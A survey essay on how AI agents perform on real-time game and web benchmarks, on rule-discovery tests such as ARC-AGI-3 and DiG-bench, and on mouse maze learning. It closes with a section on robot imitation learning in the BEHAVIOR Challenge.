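Every game also has a version that poses the same problem without time pressure. For example, the keyboard stays still while the player decides, and food in a cooking game stays the right colour once it is done. Models see screenshots and send mouse and keyboard actions. In timing tests, the connection added less than 50 milliseconds to a typical exchange, so nearly all of the delay comes from the model.

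### How much slowing the game helps

At the hardest level, Astra solved 9% of the games at normal speed and 66% of the counterparts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 5% and 57%. Aggarwal and Welleck then ran the same real-time games more slowly, without changing anything about the model. These are Astra's results with the most reasoning the researchers allowed:

| Game speed | Game time that passes during a ten-second decision | Games solved |
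|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 seconds | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 seconds | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.63 seconds | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 seconds | 57% |
| Paused | None | 75% |

The biggest gain comes between 4 and 16 times slower, where the game time that passes during a ten-second decision falls from 2.5 seconds to about 0.6. Astra can evidently play most of these games but is too slow to keep up with them at normal speed.

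The last step in the table, from 64 times slower to paused, is harder to explain. At 64 times slower, the game advances only 10 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.16 seconds during a ten-second decision, and most things on the screen hardly move in that time. Pausing the game still adds 18 percentage points. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some games remain difficult as long as anything keeps changing.

But a paused game also gives the model more information. In live and slowed play, each observation is a single screenshot, while in paused play it is three to six frames covering up to 0.8 seconds, which show the direction and speed of movement. This could also explain why Astra did better on the paused games (75%) than on the counterparts (66%), which ran live and returned one frame at a time. Pausing also raised the success of GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that costs a hundredth as much per token, from 20% to 31%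 on counterparts that involve change over time but no need to hurry. The paper doesn't report a test that pauses the game and returns a single frame, so the 18 points may come partly from better information and not just from the extra time.

Developers can set how much a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning helped Astra much more when the game gave it time. Raising the setting from low to the highest level tested took Astra from 8% to 9% at normal speed, from 42% to 57% at 64 times slower, and from 58% to 75% in paused play. At normal speed, the delay seems to have cancelled almost all of the benefit of thinking longer.

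Slowness explains a much smaller share of weaker models' failures. At the hardest level, Luna solved 1% of the real-time games and 17% of their counterparts. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with freely available weights, solved 1% of the games and 2% of the counterparts, so it would fail at almost any speed. As models become more capable, slowness accounts for a larger share of their remaining failures.

Luna also did worse on games that required more abilities at once. Reviewing agents had labelled each game by which of four abilities it required: understanding a three-dimensional scene, following changes over time, planning, and finding out how the controls work. Across all difficulty levels, Luna solved 37% of games that required one of these abilities and 7% of those that required all four. Pausing raised these figures to 56% and 23%, but the drop was still large. Games that require all four abilities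 may also be harder in other ways, so the need to combine abilities may not explain the whole drop.

About half of the games require the player to discover how something works. For these, Aggarwal and Welleck gave Luna a written guide to the controls and rules, without any answers, and its success in live play rose from 11% to 16%. Not knowing the rules was one obstacle, but Luna still failed about five times out of six with the guide. The researchers didn't repeat this test with Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of discovery by itself, because its unfamiliar games wait for the player.

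### Letting a program do the fast part

Aggarwal and Welleck also let the models write and run scripts that could request screenshots and send clicks while the models were still composing their next response. This raised Astra's success rate from 9% to 31% on the real-time games and from 66% to 74% on their counterparts. Luna improved only from 1% to 5%.

For the moving keyboard, Astra wrote a script that compared the screen with stored images of the keys, found the right key and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. In a game about a safe with turning gears, its script followed a mark on each gear, estimated how fast the gear was turning and released the clutch when the mark was about to reach its target. On a tilting board, Astra's script tracked a rolling ball and steered it from point to point but didn't get it to the goal.

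People also make part of a skill automatic through practice, but Astra can do this within a single attempt. Scripting works only when a simple program can easily recognise the important features and Astra can tell beforehand how the program should respond to them. Even with scripts, Astra remained far below the 75% it achieved in paused play.

### One person's score

The human baseline for *Gym-Anything-RT* comes from one of its two authors, who played 20 randomly chosen games at the hardest level without having seen them before. He solved nine (45%), in an average of 2.2 minutes per game. Astra took 7.2 minutes and cost $4.50 per attempt.

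With only 20 games, the author's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Even the bottom of that range is well above Astra's 9%, so the result is decent evidence that he was better than Astra at normal speed. It is weak evidence about people in general, because a benchmark author understands how the games work and what they are meant to test, which an ordinary player doesn't. He had no more practice at the individual games than the models did, though.

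Astra scored 48% with the games running 16 times slower, close to the author's 45% at full speed, and in paused play it did considerably better than he did live. If the author's score is at all typical, the model is behind because it needs far more time, not because people understand these games better. But the comparison isn't exact, because Astra's figures cover all 100 games and the author could watch continuous motion.

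### Three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a wall clock, a paused clock and a token clock, because results on a wall clock depend partly on the servers that run a model. It has 50 tasks, made up of 20 games and 30 tasks on imitation websites. In one of the games, Snake, the player has to eat five apples. In one of the web tasks, the model has to win a live auction without paying more than $3,600.

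On the token clock, every token counts towards the delay, including the model's hidden reasoning:

delay in seconds = *n* ÷ *κ*,

where *n* is the number of tokens generated before the action and *κ* is the number of tokens that fit into one simulated second. The main tests used *κ* = 64. That leaves room for an action and a sentence or two of reasoning in each second.

In one attempt at Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, the model had ten seconds for each move. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast Google model, noted the deadline in its reasoning but kept rechecking the coordinates of its move, and used 1,501 tokens on its first decision.

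- On the wall clock, where this attempt took place, the response took 12.5 seconds and the model lost on time.
- On the token clock, the same response would cost 1,501 ÷ 64 ≈ 23.5 seconds. To move within ten seconds, the model would have to stop by 640 tokens.
- On the paused clock, it would cost nothing, and the move would be in time.

Gemini's server produced about 120 tokens per second here, so the token clock would have been almost twice as strict as the wall clock. With short responses, the token clock is often more lenient, because it doesn't count the time spent sending a screenshot to the server or processing it.

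### Slow for different reasons

Tang and colleagues tested 12 models on tasks that ran in real time. Astra scored highest in a single run, at 44%, and averaged about 43% over three runs at its high reasoning setting. It solved 36% of the tasks in all three runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash came next, averaging 27% at its low reasoning setting.

They tried six of the models, but not Astra, on all three clocks. These are the percentages of tasks solved with low reasoning effort, using the first of the three runs for the wall clock:

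| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60 | 54 | 28 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 24 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 34 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16 | 22 | 16 |

Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, and a model's score can vary by more than that between runs, so only large differences in the table mean much. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 16%, 14% and 24% in its three wall-clock runs.

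Three models solved about 60% of the tasks when the clock paused while they responded, and 28% or less on the wall clock. They appear to lose time in different ways. Gemini 3.8 Flash did almost as well on the token clock as on the paused clock, so its responses are usually short enough to keep up with the task. Its much lower score on the wall clock probably comes from delays that the token clock doesn't count. Tang and colleagues reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies that run the models, which may have added to the delay.

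Kimi K3 had already lost most of its successes on the token clock. When the researchers doubled the allowance to 128 tokens per second, it solved 58% of the tasks, nearly as many as when writing took no time. It would therefore benefit from writing less before it acts. Gemini 3.8 Flash mainly needs a faster connection or server, which engineers have several ways to provide.

The last two models in the table are streaming models, which take in sound and images as they arrive and are built for quick replies. On the wall clock, GPT-Realtime-2 did about as well as Claude Opus 5. Stopping the clock more than tripled Claude's success but didn't help GPT-Realtime-2, which suggests that Claude was held back by its speed and GPT-Realtime-2 by something else.

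More reasoning helped all six models on the paused clock. Claude Opus 5 rose from 62% to 70%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 42% to 58%. On the token clock, more reasoning lowered Claude's score from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. With high effort on the wall clock, Claude solved 14% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 8%. The effect of time pressure is at least as large with high effort as with low. These results also suggest that the models don't adjust their reasoning well to the time they have.

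### Seeing one frame per second

Tang and colleagues sent the models one screenshot per second and accepted at most one action per screenshot. They chose this rate because developers mostly train and test streaming models at about the same rate. It is very slow for a game, since an enemy can turn between two screenshots and the model receives no sign of it until the next one.

This applies on the paused clock too, since the game advances a full second after every action. A model that fails there may have a sound plan but lack the information or control to carry it out. The paused results therefore underestimate what these models could do with more frames, and the 30 to 40% of tasks that the better models still fail aren't all evidence of poor judgement.

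To find out why models failed in real time, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra read the record of each attempt and choose one main cause. It labelled 2,326 failures, attributing 19% to reasoning for too long, 13% to acting when the model should have waited or the reverse, and 9% to missing a change on the screen. Another 21% ran out of time or stopped early, sometimes because of server delays, and 16% were errors in clicking or typing. These shares are rough, because some of the failures were Astra's own and the paper reports no check of its labels against human ones.

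In Highway 404, a driving game, Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and free pavement to the right. It decided to wait for a second and crashed 1.3 seconds after seeing the gap. In a web task about boat tours, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly closed bookings for two cancelled departures, but an update to an order then made places on one of them available again. Six seconds later, the model received a screenshot showing the change. It had plenty of time to react, but it waited and moved on as though the bookings were still closed, which left customers able to book a tour that wouldn't run.

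Models that respond quickly can still get the timing wrong. The three models without an adjustable reasoning setting all respond fairly quickly and almost never failed by thinking for too long. But 26% of their failures came from acting or waiting at the wrong moment, about twice the share for the other models.

### People win at games and models at web tasks

Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Five people attempted each task. In games, participants succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best AI system. On the web tasks, participants succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Astra.

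Across all 50 tasks, these figures imply that people succeeded in 33% of their attempts and Astra in 43%. Astra leads because there are more web tasks than games. With equal numbers of each, both would score about 40%, so we can't tell from the combined score which is better at acting in real time.

In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the AI systems took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. Snake and driving games are also familiar to many people, and their rules are quick to learn. The games are the part of the benchmark that best supports the claim that people are better at acting in a changing environment. Participants had only one try at each task, so the gap in scores would probably be larger with practised players.

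The web tasks depend much more on reading and on following unfamiliar rules. Participants could study the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, and the instructions stayed on the screen, but they saw the website only once the clock was running. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand the rules. A travel agent who closes cancelled bookings every day would already know them.

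The AI systems also received a list of everything they could click on and what each item was, while people had to find the buttons by looking. This is likely to help more on a crowded web page than in Snake. Paid participants in online studies also vary in how hard they try. The researchers designed the tasks to be feasible for people, so a success rate of 7.3% probably reflects deadlines and lack of practice more than the limits of human ability. It doesn't show that Astra would beat an experienced office worker.

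Speed alone isn't enough for these tasks. Jev 1.13, a model that chooses from a list of actions without writing out an answer, averaged 0.47 seconds per decision. It attempted only the web tasks, because it can't take screenshots as input, and succeeded in 18 of 90 attempts (20%). The paper's figure of 12% counts the games as failures. Astra took about four seconds per decision across the whole benchmark and solved more than twice as large a share of the web tasks. Four seconds is fast enough for many auctions and bookings, but too slow to avoid an obstacle one second away.

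### Defusing a bomb by talking

In the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, two players try to defuse a bomb before its timer runs out. The Defuser can see and handle the bomb, while the Expert, who can't see it, has the only manual. The bomb has several puzzles, such as working out which coloured wire to cut, and it explodes on the third mistake. The rules are arbitrary, so knowing about real bombs doesn't help.

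In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents play a bomb-defusal game. The ten bombs had three or four puzzles each and came from the easier end of the game's range. In the normal version, the bomb's timer keeps running while the agents compute, and both agents can work at the same time. None of the five models tested defused a bomb when it played both roles. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved five of the 34 puzzles.

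Ten pairs of people tried to defuse the same ten bombs in real time. On average, a pair defused 2.8 bombs and solved 20.8 puzzles. The best pair defused six bombs. The worst pair, the only one to defuse none, solved 18 puzzles, more than all five models combined. Nine of the 20 people had never played before, and no pair had two experienced players. People, too, usually failed because they ran out of time.

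In a second version, the timer advanced three seconds for each turn the Defuser took, no matter how long the models computed. Two of the five models then defused one bomb each. Too many mistakes accounted for 10% of GPT-5.2's failures with the timer running continuously and 67% in this version, so the extra time mostly let it get far enough to make mistakes.

Tests with only one puzzle per bomb show more clearly which failures come from slowness. Stopping the timer raised the average success rate from 9.5% to 24.4%, and Sonnet's from 12.7% to 39.1%, but the gains varied widely between puzzles. In Passwords, the Defuser clicks through letters until they spell a word from the manual. Sonnet's success rate there rose from 20% to 100%, because it needed about 44 clicks and had managed only about 34 before time ran out. In Simon Says, the Defuser must follow a growing sequence of flashing colours.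 No model solved it against the running timer. With the timer stopped, GPT-5.2 solved it in three attempts out of ten, while the other models still couldn't keep track of the sequence.

When a single agent had both the bomb and the manual, with the timer stopped, the average success rate was 25%, compared with 21% for pairs, so talking to a partner isn't the main obstacle either. But when a question about a picture of the bomb could refer to several parts of it, the models recognised this only 7% of the time. This makes them poor partners, because a Defuser that doesn't notice that "the red wire" could mean two wires won't ask which one to cut.

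These results are less current than those of the other two benchmarks. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer frontier models, and the other two models tested were small enough for the researchers to run themselves. Parekh and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning, because in early trials the models often used more than 4,000 tokens, or about a minute, on a turn. That was sensible for real-time play, but it also limited the models when the timer was stopped and they had time to reason. The 39% is therefore lower than even Sonnet could have scored without time pressure.

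People and models also played under different conditions, and Parekh and colleagues treat the human scores as a reference point, not a controlled comparison. People spoke to each other, so they could start an instruction before they had finished planning it, or shout "stop" halfway through a partner's move. The models exchanged written messages, which reached the other agent only at the start of its next turn. People could also learn from one bomb to the next, whereas the models had no earlier attempts to learn from.

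Other differences favoured the models. They could refer to the entire manual and an exact record of the conversation at any time, while people had to remember what their partner had said or ask again. Letters on the screen marked the parts the models could click. The models also had some information about the game before they started. With no manual and no partner, they solved 17% of the single-puzzle bombs, compared with 3% for a program that chose actions at random.

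The experiment also leaves out the part of the game closest to concurrent multitasking. Some bombs have "needy modules", which need attention at random moments while the Defuser is busy with another puzzle. A sound alerts the Defuser to them, even when the Defuser is looking at the other side of the bomb. Parekh and colleagues excluded these modules because the models in their set-up couldn't detect the sound.

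## Learning an unfamiliar environment by acting in it

Researchers study discovery without time pressure by putting an animal, a person or an AI agent into an unfamiliar environment without instructions and measuring how much experience it needs before it acts well. They can measure experience in rewards, actions or minutes, and the choice greatly affects how quick a learner looks.

### Mice in a dark labyrinth

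In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected each mouse's cage to a maze and left the mouse alone for seven hours. The maze had a single entrance, and its corridors branched through 63 T-junctions to 64 dead ends. A port at one dead end gave a drop of water when the mouse poked it, then nothing for 90 seconds. The maze was dark, and all junctions at the same depth had the same shape. Ten of the mice were thirsty but had no sign that the maze contained water.

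All ten mice found the port within about 33 minutes. At first, their trips from the entrance to the port could pass through hundreds of junctions. After about ten drinks they had learned to go there efficiently, and late in the night about 75% of their trips were perfect. A perfect trip takes six correct decisions, each with three options, including turning back. A mouse choosing at random would get all six right once in 729 attempts (3⁶).

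The mice weren't just following a scent trail. When the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees, so that any trail would have led to the wrong end, three of four mice still went to the correct port first.

The paper reports a learning rate 1,000 times higher than in other experiments, but those experiments were also on animals. In a common laboratory task, a mouse turns a wheel left or right depending on where a light appears. The mouse needs about 10,000 trials to reach its best performance, and still makes many mistakes then.

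Rosenberg and colleagues argue that some of the animals' behaviour is hard to explain with conventional models of reinforcement learning, in which each reward changes behaviour only slightly. One mouse found the water after 75 seconds, but its drinking rate suddenly rose fivefold at 23 minutes. About 11 minutes later, it abruptly began taking long, direct routes to the port from other parts of the maze. At least five of the ten mice showed such jumps. The researchers didn't put an artificial agent in the maze for comparison.

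The small number of rewards doesn't by itself rule out reinforcement learning, as a made-up program shows. The program keeps a score for every option at every junction, all zero at first. When a move leads to water, that option's score becomes 1. After any other move, the option's score becomes 0.9 times the best score at the place it leads to. The first visit to the water gives the last correct turn a score of 1. The second visit gives the turn before it 0.9, the third gives the turn before that 0.81, and so on. After at most six visits, each of the six correct turns has the highest score at its junction, so the program takes the perfect route if it always picks the highest score.

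But this program starts out able to tell all the junctions apart, which the mice had to learn to do in the dark. The program would also need far more than six rewards if each one made a correct turn only slightly more likely, as in the models that Rosenberg and colleagues criticise.

Counting rewards also leaves out most of a mouse's experience. A mouse in the labyrinth makes about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. Because of the 90-second wait, collecting ten drinks takes at least 13.5 minutes, enough time for about 450 decisions. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (2026), Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues used computer models of mice in another maze and concluded that much of the learning happens before the first reward. They also tested mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the brain regions usually thought to be responsible for rapid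 learning. These mice also learned the maze, but later, because they explored less efficiently.

A mouse also enters a new maze with habits that help it explore. One of Rosenberg's mice had seen half of the dead ends after 76 checks, counting repeats. A perfect explorer would need 32 checks and a random one about 139. A few turning habits, such as alternating left and right, explain most of this efficiency. They hardly varied between animals, and the researchers suggest they may be innate, since mice live in tunnels. An artificial agent without such habits would start at a disadvantage even if it learned as fast as a mouse.

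In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, eight mice learned four mazes one after another. In each maze, they took fewer unnecessary steps as they gained experience.

### Animal tests for artificial agents

The Animal-AI environment, which began as a competition in 2019, gives software agents tasks from research on animal cognition. In one, food lies inside a transparent tube, and the agent has to go round to an open end instead of pushing against the wall in front of the food. In 2022, Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of these agents with 52 children aged six to ten. The agents and children did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were better at making detours and at finding food that had gone out of sight. In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues found that language models also did worse than children. Those models are now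 several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known current test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can use up to five keys, an undo key and mouse clicks. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The official instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

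In one game, TU93, the player has to discover that a green square is the exit and that an enemy follows the player's path. Later levels add new rules or combine the old ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing video games. Nothing in a game changes between moves, so thinking slowly doesn't put the player at a disadvantage.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. Games that were too hard for people went back to their designers, so the selection favours people, much as Narayanan says the examples behind Moravec's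 paradox do.

The score depends on the number of actions. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI agent used, the score for a completed level is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, one that needs ten times as many scores 1%, and one that doesn't finish the level scores zero. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so finishing a few levels very quickly can't make up for failing the others.

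Suppose that a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each, and that an agent completes the first four in 20, 40, 20 and 40 actions. It gets 100%, 25%, 100% and 25% for these levels and nothing for the last one:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 37%.

This agent completed four of five levels but scored only 37%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the public games that the average human tester would also have scored far below 100%, at 48%.

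### Six months of scores

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same type of harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these scores come from the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation doesn't publish.

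It is unclear how much of this rise came from better general learning. The Decoder noted that Anthropic hadn't explained Opus 5's jump, and the publication considered targeted training a plausible cause. Keeping the games secret stops developers from training on them directly, but not from training on thousands of similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's number for each colour in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the numbering or the benchmark's name.

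### What the model keeps between moves

The two September scores come from the same model with the same weights. They differ in what the model could remember.

The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible reply. The harness also removes the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. OpenAI examined this setup in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just 7.8%. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

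OpenAI then changed two settings. The new harness kept the private reasoning from turn to turn, and it replaced a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it generated about six times fewer tokens. The company has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggests, but ARC Prize found the same pattern when it tested Astra in both ways:

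| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The often-quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At high effort, the memory features raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost from about $40,700 to $18,800. The effort setting hardly mattered with these features, but without them more effort usually helped, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct so much on each turn. The exception was the low setting, which did worse than none.

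The memory features contain no hints about the games, so Astra could work out the rules by itself, and its lower score comes largely from losing what it had worked out. The lower score still shows a weakness, because the standard harness lets a model write down anything, and a model that always recorded the right information would lose much less.

Other harnesses can contain a lot of human knowledge. In a variant of one public game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, BP35, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. Harness scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* range from 5.2% to 95.3% on the public games. ARC Prize put as much human intelligence as it could into the highest-scoring harness. Such a score may mainly reflect what the harness's designers knew about the games.

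The standard harness makes sense for comparing models with one another because it tests them all the same way. The version with memory seems fairer for comparing AI with people, since people keep their thoughts from one move to the next. It still isn't a perfect match, because Astra could draw on a long record of the game, while the human testers had no scratch pad.

With its memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even if AI learned to solve the games. The human testers had some reason to act quickly rather than think for long, though, because they had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a $5 bonus for finishing a game, regardless of how many actions they took.

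People also cost far less. ARC Prize puts their pay at about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while Astra's high-effort run with memory works out to about $340 per game.

### How people and models find the rules

Action counts don't show what players were thinking, so Liu, Warrier and colleagues (*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, 2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games. They compared 144 successful attempts from 64 participants with published records of AI agents, many of which used special harnesses. One harness, *VISTA* (2026), stores what the model has seen so the model can look it up later. Another, *Schema* (2026), has the model write a program that imitates the game.

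People and models both compared the games with things they already knew, in about a quarter of the human attempts and a fifth of the successful AI attempts. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one. Both groups corrected about three quarters of their mistaken beliefs about the rules (11 of 15 for people and 451 of 593 for models).

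People and AI agents differed most clearly in how precisely they described the rules. Half of the human attempts included a rough description, such as that an enemy follows the player, without the distance, compared with only 14.3% of the successful AI attempts. One AI agent instead recorded the five rows that an enemy patrolled and the length of its round trip. People also explored more often without a particular idea to test.

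Speech and written reasoning are hard to compare, however. A person who says "it follows me" may know more than they say, whereas a model has to write down an exact position to remember it. Liu and colleagues also collected only successful human attempts, so their data can't show which habits lead to success. The study is best read as evidence that models now learn these games in a broadly similar way to people, by guessing, testing and correcting themselves.

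### Discovery without pictures

In ARC-AGI-3, players must interpret a picture as well as discover the rules. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to test discovery on its own with 70 games made of short strings of text, which language models read more easily than pictures. Players must work out both the rules and the goal. One game has the rule that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many of the games include a separate area for experiments, and players lose no points for extra actions within the step limit.

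In another game, a player has learned that activating the letter "n" builds a bridge. The next level has a barrier three characters wide, and the bridge is too short to cross it. By experimenting, the player can discover that standing on the symbol "~" while activating the "n" makes the bridge three times as long.

Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the main test, won 50 of the 70 games. At least one person won each game on a first attempt, but this comparison favors people because it sets the best of many people against a single model. At least one of the models won 57 of the games, including only nine of the 20 hardest.

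Battleday and colleagues recruited the human players through professional networks, universities and puzzle-solving communities. Some played a single game for more than an hour, and the instructions encouraged them to use pen and paper. The researchers used the human results only to confirm that people could win the games. The results are good evidence that skilled people could discover things that these models couldn't, but they don't show how well an ordinary person would do. The researchers finished their AI runs in August, before the release of Astra.

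To test whether discovering the rules was the obstacle, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and goal, but no strategy. It won 69 games, compared with 18 when it had to find out the rules itself, and it almost stopped using the area for experiments. A written guide had helped much less in the *Gym-Anything-RT* games, where a model also had to see and react in time.

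More elaborate software didn't help on DiG-bench as it had on ARC-AGI-3. The agent product Prime Agent had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games using Opus 5, but on the 20 hardest DiG-bench games it did no better than Opus 5 with a basic harness. The basic harness already kept each model's reasoning between turns where the provider allowed it, so more elaborate software had less to improve.

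This detail also matters for a disagreement about why models did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. Battleday and colleagues turned five of its games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people. The same model had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games in March. Battleday and colleagues see this as a sign that the difficulty was partly visual. The ARC Prize Foundation denies that perception held models back, because models could solve some of the same pictures with the right harness. If Gemini played the text versions with the basic harness, it could both keep its reasoning and read the games more easily, so either change could explain the improvement. Five games are also too few to show what would happen on the rest.

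### Learning without changing the weights

In 2026, the neuroscientist Mackenzie Mathis argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that animals adapt continuously, while most AI systems are fixed after training. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) similarly argues that even small animal brains adapt to changing surroundings with a flexibility that the most advanced AI systems lack.

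The obvious reply is that a model with fixed weights can still learn from its context, meaning everything the harness feeds it, including the history of the game. Its choice of action depends on both:

*a* = *f*(*w*, *c*),

where *a* is the action, *w* stands for the weights and *c* for the context. Training changes *w*. Playing a game changes only *c*, but that can be enough to turn a model that doesn't know what a key does into one that uses it correctly.

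OpenAI's experiment is good evidence for this reply. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same weights in both conditions, and its score nearly tripled when it could keep more of its earlier reasoning. If it had learned the solutions during training, losing that reasoning should have mattered much less. For a single game, adaptation within the context now seems to work about as well as a person's learning, and in Astra's case with fewer actions.

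The two kinds of adaptation differ in what remains after the game is over. In DiG-bench, some models played the same game more than once, each time with an empty context. Nothing carried over between attempts, so the researchers could average them. They had to discard people's second attempts because people remembered the first. The mice in Zheng's study still remembered their maze after several weeks.

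A developer can save the context and reload it, but a growing history causes its own problems. Battleday and colleagues had the impression that Gemini played worse as its history grew, and in Chattaraj and Raj's experiment, models gave outdated values more often as updates accumulated. A summary keeps the history short but may leave out something that matters later. Changing the weights avoids rereading the history but can damage older skills.

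None of these tests directly compares the two kinds of learning. A researcher could let one copy of a model play a game while keeping its history in context, and train another copy on the same history. Testing both on a new level of the same game would show which kind of learning transfers better. Testing them again with empty contexts, on that game and on older tasks, would show how much of the learning lasts and what the training damaged.

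Brains probably use something like both methods. Buschman's monkeys carried an estimate of the current task from block to block, which is much like a context. The mice that remembered a maze for weeks must have stored it in a more lasting form. Mathis's criticism therefore applies most strongly to an agent that has to keep learning for months, and only weakly to one that has to work out a single new game.

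## Robots doing household work

A robot that has worked out that a glass belongs in the dishwasher still has to pick it up without dropping or crushing it, whereas a player in ARC-AGI-3 who has worked out what to do only has to press a key. Most robots that handle household objects learn to grasp and move them by imitating people.

### Learning from recorded movements

Vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, learn mainly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition in simulated housework, supplies such recordings. According to its *Call for Participation*, operators used a control system called JoyLo to move a simulated robot's base, torso, arms and grippers. The 2026 challenge has 20,000 recordings, 200 for each of 100 tasks, totaling about 1,950 hours. Each recording pairs the robot's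 camera and joint readings with the operator's actions 30 times a second.

Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, and add a smaller network that produces movements. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this type. At each training step, the model receives camera images, joint positions and the task, and has to reproduce the operator's next 30 movements. A short sequence of movements from one run of the model is called an action chunk.

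Training a network to output a single best movement works badly when people do the same task in different ways. If half the operators reach around a vase on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the vase. Larchenko's model instead uses flow matching, a method in which it learns to turn random numbers into plausible movements.

Let *a* be the operator's movement, *ε* a random number and *t* a mixing level between 0 and 1. The training program computes

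*x* = *tε* + (1 − *t*)*a*,

and the network has to predict *v* = *ε* − *a* from *x*, *t* and the observation. Suppose the operator turned a joint by 4 degrees, the random number is −2 and *t* is 0.5. Then *x* = 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and the right answer is *v* = −2 − 4 = −6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. When the robot is working, there is no operator to copy, so the model starts from a random number at *t* = 1 and subtracts small fractions of its predicted *v* until *t* reaches 0. With correct predictions, it moves from −2 through 1 to 4, the operator's movement. A real chunk has 30 movements of 21 numbers each.

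This training rewards the robot for imitating the operator, whether or not the task succeeds. The BEHAVIOR recordings also contain only successful attempts, which left the 2025 robot from Larchenko's team, Robot Learning Collective, unprepared for its own mistakes. When it missed an object, it closed its gripper on nothing and didn't try again, because operators rarely had to reopen an empty gripper. After the team added a rule that opened any fully closed gripper, the robot recovered much more often.

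Many moments in a task also look alike. A pot of water looks the same before and after someone salts it, so a robot that acts only on the current image may salt it twice or not at all. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), He, Ye and colleagues gave their controlling network the current image and two others from the previous two seconds. A separate network used a longer history to estimate how far the task had progressed.

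### Where the 88% comes from

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested a simulated robot with a wheeled base, two arms and simple grippers on 50 tasks that lasted 6.6 minutes on average. The *Challenge Leaderboard* lists 18 entries. The winner, Robot Learning Collective, met every goal of a task in 12.4% of its attempts on the hidden test, and five entries never completed a task.

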